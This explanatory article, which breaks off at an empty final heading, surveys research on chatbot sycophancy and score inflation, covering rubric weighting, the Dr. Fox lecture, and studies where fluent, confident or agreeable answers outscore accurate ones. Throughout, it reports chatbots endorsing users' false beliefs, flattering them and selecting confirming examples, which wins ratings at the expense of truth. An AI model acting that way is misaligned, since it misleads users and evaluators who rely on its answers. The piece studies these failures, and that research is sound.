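# Sycophancy and score inflation in chatbot answers: why a model can win on rated depth and originality while being less accurate

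## What does it mean for a chatbot answer to be rated better than it is?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and requests in ordinary language. Nearly all of today's chatbots run on a large language model, which learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. People who build or buy chatbots need to know which one answers better. A computer can check the answer to a sum, because there is only one right result. But many questions, such as whether to sign a lease or why a war began, have no answer key, so somebody has to read the answer and judge it.

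That judgment produces a rating, which is the score or preference a person or model gives an answer, whether or not the answer deserves it. Ratings decide which model wins a comparison, and developers also use them to train new models, so it matters what raises them. Greater accuracy should raise an answer's rating. Accuracy here means the share of an answer's checkable claims that are correct, so an answer with twenty checkable claims, fifteen of them correct, has an accuracy of 75%.

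Score inflation is the part of a rating that does not reflect the quality the evaluator wants to measure. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the prose reads smoothly, nine out of ten can be an accurate score for an answer that is smooth but false. The score becomes inflated when someone treats it, or a total that includes it, as a sign that the answer is good.

### How people and models score answers

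Evaluators mostly use rubrics, pairwise comparisons and AI judges, often in combination. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a rater uses to score an answer. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers and picks the better one, without having to decide what a score of seven means. An AI judge is a language model that rates answers in place of a person, and it can use either method.

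Most research on AI judges has used either pairwise comparison or a single score for each answer, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Rubrics with a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion are a newer alternative, now used to test medical chat and how well models follow instructions. Their appeal is that each question can have its own criteria and the judge makes a series of small decisions instead of one large one.

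Setting up an AI judge takes little more than a written instruction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives a sample in which the model must rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, write out its reasoning, and then give one whole number. The sample includes no guidance on how to score an answer that is very clear but half wrong, so the judge has to weigh clarity against accuracy itself, and a reader can't tell from the score how it did so. The handbook also describes giving the judge a reference answer for comparison, and recommends this for factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

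### From several scores to one number

A weighted rubric makes the trade-off explicit. The usual formula, which Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, set out for rubrics with *K* criteria, is a weighted sum:

*S* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ

Here *v* is the result on each criterion and *w* is its weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Yang and colleagues set *v* to 1 if a criterion is met and 0 if it is not, but the arithmetic is the same for marks out of ten.

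A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. It also limits how much any one failure can lower the total. If accuracy carries 20% of the weight, an answer that scores zero for accuracy and ten for everything else still gets eight out of ten.

In an invented example, two chatbots explain why a bridge collapsed. Answer A lists six causes, makes an unexpected comparison with bone fractures, and expresses no uncertainty. Answer B gives two causes in plain prose and expresses uncertainty about a third.

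| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 20% | 9 | 7 |
| Depth | 30% | 9 | 6 |
| Originality | 30% | 8 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 20% | 4 | 9 |
| **Weighted total** | **100%** | **7.7** | **6.5** |

A's total is 1.8 + 2.7 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 7.7, and B's is 1.4 + 1.8 + 1.5 + 1.8 = 6.5. A gains 2.2 points on B through fluency, depth and originality, and loses only 1.0 on accuracy. If the accuracy scores follow the share of correct claims, about six in ten of A's checkable claims are wrong, against one in ten of B's. B would overtake A only if the weight on accuracy rose to a little over 35%.

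### Three causes of an undeserved win

In the bridge example, the rater caught the errors and gave A a four for accuracy, but accuracy had too little weight for this to change the result. A starker example from Yang and colleagues uses a rubric that weights every criterion equally. One answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Another gets the capital wrong but scores higher because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Yang and colleagues also note that when several criteria overlap, an answer can get credit three times for the same recommendation and beat a more informative answer. An evaluator can fix all of these problems by changing the rubric or its weights, without reading the answers again.

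Reweighting helps much less when the rater doesn't see the errors. Suppose the person scoring Answer A knows nothing about bridges, finds the explanation convincing and gives it an eight for accuracy, which raises its total to 8.5. Even if accuracy made up half the weight, with the other weights reduced in proportion, A would still score higher than B. Raters miss errors because they lack the knowledge, time or sources to check, and AI judges are also open to a halo effect, in which one good quality, such as fluency, raises the scores for unrelated ones.

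Raters often don't know whether a claim in an answer is true. A claim that nobody has checked may well be true, so it should not be confused with one that conflicts with the evidence. Suppose an answer makes twenty checkable claims, and a rater looks up eight and finds seven correct. The answer's accuracy is then between 35% (if all twelve unchecked claims are wrong) and 95% (if all twelve are right). A rater who sees nothing suspicious in the other twelve and scores them as correct is reporting 95% as if it had been measured. Marking them all wrong would be just as arbitrary. Opinions and matters of taste don't count toward accuracy, because no evidence would settle them.

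An answer can also win because the rater likes being agreed with. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model several sets of standing instructions. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, another was told to agree and validate even if that made it less accurate, and a baseline version had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, the accuracy-first version was 81.9% accurate, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly agreeable version 8.7%. Two groups of about 200 people then used the assistants, one to discuss policy questions such as a four-day working week and the other to get feedback on emails. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

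This is good but somewhat indirect evidence that people rate a chatbot lower when it resists them. The accuracy figures come from a separate test, so the participants were not choosing between a right answer and a wrong one, and some of the lower ratings may have been a reaction to tone. People also did not rate the openly sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline, which was already quite agreeable and took the user's side 71.7% of the time on one set of opinion questions.

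### Pleasing the person who asks and pleasing the person who grades

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear, at the expense of truth or sound advice. Agreeing with the user is not sycophantic in itself. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) illustrates the difference with a subtraction problem. If a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, that is sycophantic agreement because the claim is false, whereas agreeing that the answer is 6 would be genuine agreement. The paper treats exaggerated praise of the user as a separate behaviour, which can accompany a right or wrong answer.

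Beyond clear cases like this one, researchers use the word "sycophancy" loosely. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours by whether they concern the user's positions or the user as a person, and by whether they are open or work through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four of the papers covered models openly giving in to users on checkable claims. Only one covered models quietly lowering their standards to suit a user's presumed ability. The choice of behaviour can reverse a result. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on one benchmark and the least sycophantic on another, which is built around social situations. Of the 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, though they disagreed a good deal about which behaviours count. Ye and colleagues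 use the word for a pattern in a model's output, without assuming any intention on the model's part.

Most of these definitions describe sycophancy as directed at the user. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), for example, describes a failure at the boundary between social alignment (fitting the answer to the user) and epistemic integrity (keeping it faithful to the truth). Writing to appeal to whoever grades the answer is a separate problem. Headings, a confident tone and academic vocabulary can impress a reader whose opinions never came up in the conversation. A simple way to separate the two is to change the opinion the user states and ask the same question again, because a sycophantic answer will change with the opinion but the polish will not. An older description covers both problems. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes, wrote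 of sycophants who do whatever makes you happy in the short term or who satisfy the letter of your instructions, regardless of later consequences. Satisfying the letter of the instructions comes close to writing for a rubric.

When users rate replies to their own questions, for instance with a thumbs-up button or as participants did in Naveed and Fain's study, flattery and polish raise the same score, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. When a hired rater or an AI judge grades someone else's conversation, flattering the asker doesn't directly raise the score. It may still do so indirectly if the grader shares the asker's opinion or treats warmth towards the user as a mark of good service.

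### The Dr. Fox lecture

This problem existed in teaching long before chatbots. In 1970, a professional actor posing as Dr. Myron L. Fox gave a lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" to a small group of American university teachers on a course about health education. According to *Forførende entusiasme*, a Norwegian review of the research (Strømsø, 2016), the experimenters had rewritten a popular article on game theory to fill it with ambiguities, invented terms and contradictions. They coached the actor to deliver it with lively gestures and jokes, then showed a film of the talk to two more groups.

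Merritt (2008) writes in *Bias, the Brain, and Student Evaluations of Teaching* that the 55 listeners in the three audiences were overwhelmingly positive. They praised Fox's warm manner, but they also credited him with a good analysis of the subject, which he had not given. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly, who published the study in 1973, concluded that an audience's satisfaction may be little more than an illusion of having learned.

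The study's design could not support that conclusion. It had no control group, and its questionnaire asked for yes-or-no answers, which encourages people to answer yes. The organisers had also introduced Fox as an authority. Ware himself conceded the main gap a year later. In *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974), he and Williams noted that nobody had tested the listeners or asked them whether they had learned anything.

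Ware and Williams ran the controlled version, in which the same actor recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures covered 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, each in a lively and a flat delivery. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test. With the flat delivery, the average rating fell from 48.7 to 35.5 when coverage dropped from 26 points to 14. With the lively delivery, it fell only from 58.0 to 53.9 when coverage dropped from 26 points to 4, a difference that could be chance, even though average test scores fell from 12.5 to 9.5. But the lively delivery also raised test scores, and students who saw the lively lecture with 4 points did exactly as well as those who saw the flat one with 26, so some of the extra rating was deserved. A 1982 meta-analysis of twelve such studies, summarised by Strømsø, found that enthusiasm had a substantial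 effect on ratings and much less on learning, while the reverse was true of content.

In 2014 Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to several groups of students. The students still rated Fox favourably when the questions were worded in reverse and the flattering introduction was left out, according to *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014). Peer and Babad also asked whether the students had learned anything, which the 1973 study had not done, and most said no. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) concluded that the lecture had entertained its audience without deceiving it. That conclusion is slightly too strong. Kurtz wrote that almost all the students denied having learned, but Strømsø went through the results and found that about 30% thought they had learned something. In conversation,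 participants who already knew game theory called the content meaningless, though they also found Dr. Fox engaging.

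## Do people rate confident, fluent answers higher even when they are wrong?

The Dr. Fox researchers compared lively lectures with flat ones. This comparison is easier to control with chatbots, because a researcher can have a model explain the same answer in several styles and look up whether the answer is right. These experiments mostly show that people trust longer or more assertive answers more, though these qualities do little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. But people accept fewer wrong answers when the wording shows them where to be careful, and some of them check the answers.

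### Longer explanations, higher confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that answers from three language models were correct. Each participant saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects or trivia, along with a model's answer and explanation for each. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly.

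In one set of experiments, 179 of the participants saw explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. A third version stated only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Although the answer to each question was the same in all three versions, participants were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with none.

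Longer explanations did not help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which is the probability that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no real difference between the two.

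Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60 with the explanations that the models wrote by default. The models' internal confidence (the probability a model assigns to its answer) scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations didn't convey it. When the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, UC Irvine (2025) pointed out that chatbots did not normally say how confident they were.

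These participants estimated correctness rather than grading quality, and the researchers told those with trivia questions not to look anything up. But a rater who scores an answer's accuracy without checking it is making much the same estimate.

### Bad medical advice and irrelevant citations

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer 150 questions that patients had asked on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer health questions. Four practising physicians rated the accuracy of each AI answer, and their ratings placed 44% of the answers in a low-accuracy group.

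In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' replies. Average trust, on a five-point scale, was 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 respectively. The differences between the low-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' replies could be due to chance, but participants gave no sign of trusting the low-accuracy answers less. They also said they would be about as likely to follow the advice in those answers as in the doctors' replies.

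Clear writing may explain part of this. Participants found the doctors' replies harder to understand, and some of those replies had typing errors and tangled sentences. Length can't be the reason, since word counts did not differ significantly. An answer was also labelled "low accuracy" even if one physician marked it accurate and the other three marked it "maybe", so some of the advice that the public trusted was doubtful rather than wrong.

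Citations can also make an answer more appealing, because a link looks like evidence even to a reader who never opens it. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes on a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots, usually with web search, and picked the better answer. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates from pairwise comparisons how strongly each feature of an answer is associated with winning. Longer answers and answers with more citations won more often.

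For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones, where a positive number means more wins. Irrelevant citations were therefore associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect, but the sample may have been too small to show one.

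Miroyan and colleagues stress that all of these are correlations. Answers with many citations may be better in other ways that voters noticed, and a claim with an irrelevant citation is unsupported but not necessarily false. Voters also seem to care less about length when they want a single fact. The coefficient for length was 0.334 across all questions but 0.156 for simple factual look-ups. An evaluator can adjust votes for length and format, but that doesn't show whether a source supports a claim.

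### The first warnings

Researchers noticed the problem soon after ChatGPT appeared, when many developers hoped to match it cheaply by training smaller, open models on its answers. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built several of these imitations and had 71 crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) compare them with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

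On a test of factual knowledge, the same kind of training lowered one model's score from 17 to 10 and a larger model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. The share of their answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and they began to use lists where ChatGPT did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers who lack expertise or time can miss errors in confident, well-structured answers. The evidence for this was indirect, because the factual test used different questions from the ones the crowdworkers saw.

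*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this more directly by giving several models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers then marked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers did. Compared with ordinary answers, this gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers even reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

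Assertive answers also got better overall ratings, and cautious ones got the worst. Across all the answers, the correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68, where 1 would be perfect. One weakness of the experiment is that the instructions changed the content as well as the tone. For example, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and Hosking and colleagues had to leave refusals out of the comparison. They also acknowledge that their own error labels weren't strictly unbiased. The later experiment by Steyvers and colleagues avoids both problems because it kept the model's answer the same and used an answer key to check whether it was right.

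In 2023, Samia Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers by people. According to Hosking and colleagues, participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 39% of the time, even though 52% of its answers contained errors, and Kabir's team attributed this to a wordy, chatty style. Participants did not prefer ChatGPT in most cases. The figures also don't show how often they chose a wrong answer over a right one, because the 52% covers all of ChatGPT's answers, including those they didn't prefer.

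### Why fluency stands in for accuracy

Raters can see at once whether an answer is fluent, well organised and confident, but to judge its accuracy they have to check each claim against a reliable source. At three minutes a claim, an answer with twenty checkable claims would take an hour. A crowdworker who earns the same fee whether or not they check has little reason to do so, and a rater who doesn't know the subject may not recognise which claims look suspicious.

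Raters who can't tell whether an answer is accurate still have to score it, so they rely on the qualities they can see. Hosking and colleagues make this argument, drawing on earlier research into the shortcuts crowdworkers take, and their data fit it. When several crowdworkers marked the same answers, their agreement was 0.94 (where 1 is perfect) on whether the model had refused to answer, which is easy to see, but only 0.64 on whether the answer contained a factual error. Factual errors also lowered the overall ratings given by a separate group much less than refusals did.

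A first impression can affect scores for unrelated qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but didn't make their facts less true, and Hosking and colleagues had told crowdworkers to judge facts in absolute terms. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in these answers, a reverse halo effect in which one bad quality lowers the score for another. Adding a separate accuracy score to a rubric therefore doesn't guarantee that the score measures accuracy.

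Relying on the model can be sensible for someone who knows little about the subject. In the multiple-choice experiments, Steyvers and colleagues also asked participants to answer the questions themselves while seeing the model's answer. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### When checking is easy

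If effort were the whole explanation, people with a search engine open beside the chatbot should catch most of its mistakes. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (*The Decision to Verify*, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. For every participant, three of those answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could use any source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

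Many people did check the chatbot's answers. Eighty-two people opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 did so for none. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and people were more likely to check when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. They were not detectably more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong.

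Opening more ordinary websites was not associated with more accurate final answers either. This may be partly because Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results. A quick search might well have helped on easier questions. People who tended to consult other AI tools did get more questions right.

Some participants got a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it, after adjustment for other factors. It did not significantly change how many questions participants got right. The participants had agreed to install tracking software, and many others dropped out at that point, so the share of people who check may differ among ordinary users.

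### Experts and lay raters

An expert can recognise many false claims without looking them up. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, the public accepted most of the answers that the physicians doubted. Gudibande and colleagues recommended bringing in domain experts for this reason, and they also recommended harder prompts.

Experts have biases too. Shekar and colleagues also had physicians score AI answers alongside doctors' replies. Physicians who knew the source of each answer gave the AI answers significantly lower marks for accuracy, while those who didn't know scored AI answers and doctors' replies about the same. The physicians who knew were three of the four who had set the original accuracy labels, so some answers labeled low-accuracy may have been better than their label, and the real gap between physicians and the public may be smaller than it looks. Hiding the source from expert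 raters would be a simple way to avoid this bias.

Knowing the subject helps people when a chatbot is wrong, and so does knowing about chatbots. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who were more familiar with AI did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, even though they didn't check more often. They may have been better at weighing what they found.

On open-ended requests, experts and users can disagree without either being wrong. Three experts judged 100 of the answer pairs in Search Arena and agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, excluding ties. Miroyan and colleagues expected some disagreement, since only the person who asks a question knows exactly what they wanted. Expert judgments are most useful for claims that evidence can settle.

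### When confidence is a useful cue

People use confidence as a cue to accuracy because it often works with other people. It works when a speaker sounds sure more often on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose a colleague answers 100 hard questions and gets half of them right. She sounds sure on 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. So 45 of her 60 sure-sounding answers are right, or 75%.

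Suppose another chatbot also gets half of the questions right but sounds sure on 95% of them, whether it is right or wrong. Its sure-sounding answers have a 50% chance of being correct, the same as any of its answers. If a better chatbot is right 95% of the time, its record makes it reasonable to believe it in most cases, but its tone still doesn't show which 5% of its answers are wrong.

An experiment from September 2026 shows how much a good confidence signal can help and how hard it is to produce one. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system picks one and reports back. They showed 210 people records of this and asked what they would do after each move, such as accept it or undo it. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Each participant saw one of five versions.

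| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system's original messages | 79% | 78% |
| The messages plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description plus hedges that the researchers put on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description plus hedges based on the model's own reported uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original messages plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

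With the original messages, participants accepted wrong moves as often as right ones, and rated the AI system's apparent confidence at 85.5 out of 100. Precise descriptions helped because participants could compare them with the instruction. When the researchers also hedged about half of the wrong moves, participants accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted most of the right ones, doing about as well as people who could see the board. This shows that people can use well-placed hedges to judge answers. However, the experiment tested puzzle moves, and factual claims are often harder to check against something the reader can see.

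The researchers could place those hedges well because they already knew which moves were wrong, information a chatbot in ordinary use doesn't have. When the hedges were based on the model's own reported uncertainty, participants still accepted half of the wrong moves and rejected more of the correct ones. They accepted 49% of correct moves that carried a needless hedge, against 87% of the same moves without it. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have fallen on wrong moves nearly as often.

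Steyvers and colleagues got a better result with exam and trivia questions, where the models' internal confidence was a better guide to accuracy. From the judgements they had collected, they selected those in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't identify the right one.

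Ratings can discourage chatbots from hedging, even when a hedge would warn the reader about a mistake. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the cautious answers got the worst ratings even though they contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues argued in 2024 that training on human feedback can make models overconfident because it penalises expressions of uncertainty.

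## How does agreeing with the user raise an answer's rating?

When the person who asks a question also rates the answer, they judge it partly by what they already believe. Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks two chatbots to confirm it. One agrees, and the other replies that the capital is Canberra. The user may give the second answer a lower rating because it looks wrong to them. Many people also like to hear that they are right, especially about their own behaviour, so agreement can raise a rating even when the question has no factual answer.

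Agreement often deserves a good rating. It is justified when the evidence supports the user's claim, or when the user expresses a preference or feeling that the chatbot has no grounds to correct. It is sycophantic when the chatbot endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. A thumbs-up looks the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to find out whether the user was right.

### Agreement in preference data

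Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairwise comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of winning, with the other features held equal.

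Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a win. But the advantage was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers also won more often.

Sharma and colleagues also showed crowdworkers two answers to each of 266 misconceptions, one endorsing it and one correcting it. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Because they were judging someone else's mistake and could not look anything up, the experiment measured how well people detect a convincing falsehood. It provides little evidence about how they react when a chatbot agrees with them.

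Neither analysis separated justified agreement from sycophancy in everyday questions. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that distinction for HH-RLHF and two other datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. The model's judgments matched those of the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 test items.

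| Dataset | Who chose | Winner agreed more | Equal | Winner agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. When they differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 59% figure is close to what Sharma and colleagues found.

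Much of the preference for agreeable answers was for justified agreement. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

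Chatbot Arena fits that conclusion less well than the other datasets do. Its largest reported gap, 23.4 points, was for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. For the same kind of claim, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The gap in Chatbot Arena also grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users who ask their own questions, so these results would be expected if people reward agreement more when the problem is their own.

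In Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, winning answers were only slightly more likely than losing ones to endorse a claim that needed correcting. The scale also counts a gentle correction as more agreeable than a blunt one, and some voters may have been choosing politeness. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison is inconclusive.

### Rating advice about your own conflict

Researchers can test the effect of agreement more directly by randomly assigning people to receive it or not. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two such experiments with 1,604 people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 804 participants imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and participants read an AI reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour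 or sided with the forum. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed either to endorse their behaviour or to challenge it.

In both experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies about 9% higher in quality. Participants who received these replies also felt more in the right, by 62% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 10% respectively. People gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship, including in conflicts where outsiders had judged them to be at fault.

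Cheng and colleagues added a third experiment before *Science* published the study in March 2026, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In it, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Participants rated replies higher when they thought a person had written them, but endorsement raised the ratings in both groups.

Tone is a less likely explanation here than in Naveed and Fain's study. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately in the first experiment, making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like, and found no significant effect on rated quality.

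A bigger limitation is that every reply either endorsed the participant or disapproved, so the difference in ratings may be partly due to participants marking down criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants were probably in the right, so endorsing them would have been justified.

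### Do people notice sycophancy?

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that researchers rarely ask people whether an answer seems sycophantic. They reviewed studies that measured sycophancy in several ways, such as giving the model a description of the user or asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, but none measured how people perceived the behaviour. They suggest a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias", for tests without human judgements.

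The listed studies date from 2022 to 2024, before the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Those experiments asked people to rate quality and trust, not simply whether a reply was sycophantic. Participants often described the chatbot that endorsed them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If people mistake sycophancy for fairness, they will miss many cases when asked to spot it. Their perceptions still help explain why a sycophantic answer gets a good rating.

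### Training a model to be warm

Developers often train chatbots to sound warm and empathetic, but OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tests whether warmth affects accuracy. The researchers rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and gave them factual and medical questions.

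The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. The warm models also made about seven points more errors when the user gave no opinion, so only about four of the 11 points can be attributed to sycophancy toward the stated belief.

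To test whether any further training would make the models less accurate, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth itself caused most of the warm models' extra errors. Telling models to be warm, without any training, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

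*Nature* published the study in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmer chatbots were up to 30% less accurate. That figure is the top of the range and well above the average. The experiments tested accuracy and did not include human ratings of the warm models.

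### Misleading someone with true examples

A chatbot can also mislead by choosing which true things to show. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied this with a classic puzzle. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to guess the rule they follow. Many people guess something like "even numbers rising by two", but in this version the rule was only that all three numbers are even.

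Examples that look helpful can make a wrong guess seem certain. Suppose, for illustration, that a player thinks a rule is equally likely to be "even numbers rising by two" (the narrow rule) or "any even numbers" (the broad rule). There are 100 possible sequences of even numbers, and ten of them rise by two. The chatbot shows 8-10-12. If it picked at random from the sequences that fit the rule, this one would have a 1-in-10 chance under the narrow rule and a 1-in-100 chance under the broad one. The player's confidence in the narrow rule should therefore rise from 50% to 91%, and a second such sequence would raise it to 99%.

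But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fits the player's guess, it would have shown a sequence like that whichever rule was true. So the example is no evidence for the guess, and even a perfectly logical player who treats it as evidence will go wrong. A random sequence of even numbers would have ruled out the narrow rule nine times out of ten.

Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version, which they write as:

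E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

Here *h* is a possible rule, *d*₀ is the first example, *d*₁ is an extra example chosen to fit the player's guess, and E is the average over many players and examples. Seeing *d*₁ doesn't change the average belief in each rule, but individual players become surer of their first guess.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The chatbot's instructions differed between groups.

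| What the chatbot did | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that broke the player's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the player's thinking | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that fitted the player's guess | 8.4% |
| Followed no special instructions about sequences | 5.9% |

Players did about as badly with the default chatbot as with the one that deliberately confirmed their guesses. Their confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and 9.5 with the confirming one. It fell by 56.8 points with random sequences, which was reasonable because most of those players still had not found the rule. More players in that group left before giving a final confidence rating, so the difference in confidence is less certain than the difference in how often players found the rule.

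A rater who checked the confirming chatbot's examples would have found that every sequence obeyed the rule, so the chatbot could be perfectly accurate and still strengthen a false belief. The puzzle is abstract, though, and players had nothing at stake. They also didn't rate the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have preferred the confirming one.

### Changing the user's opinion

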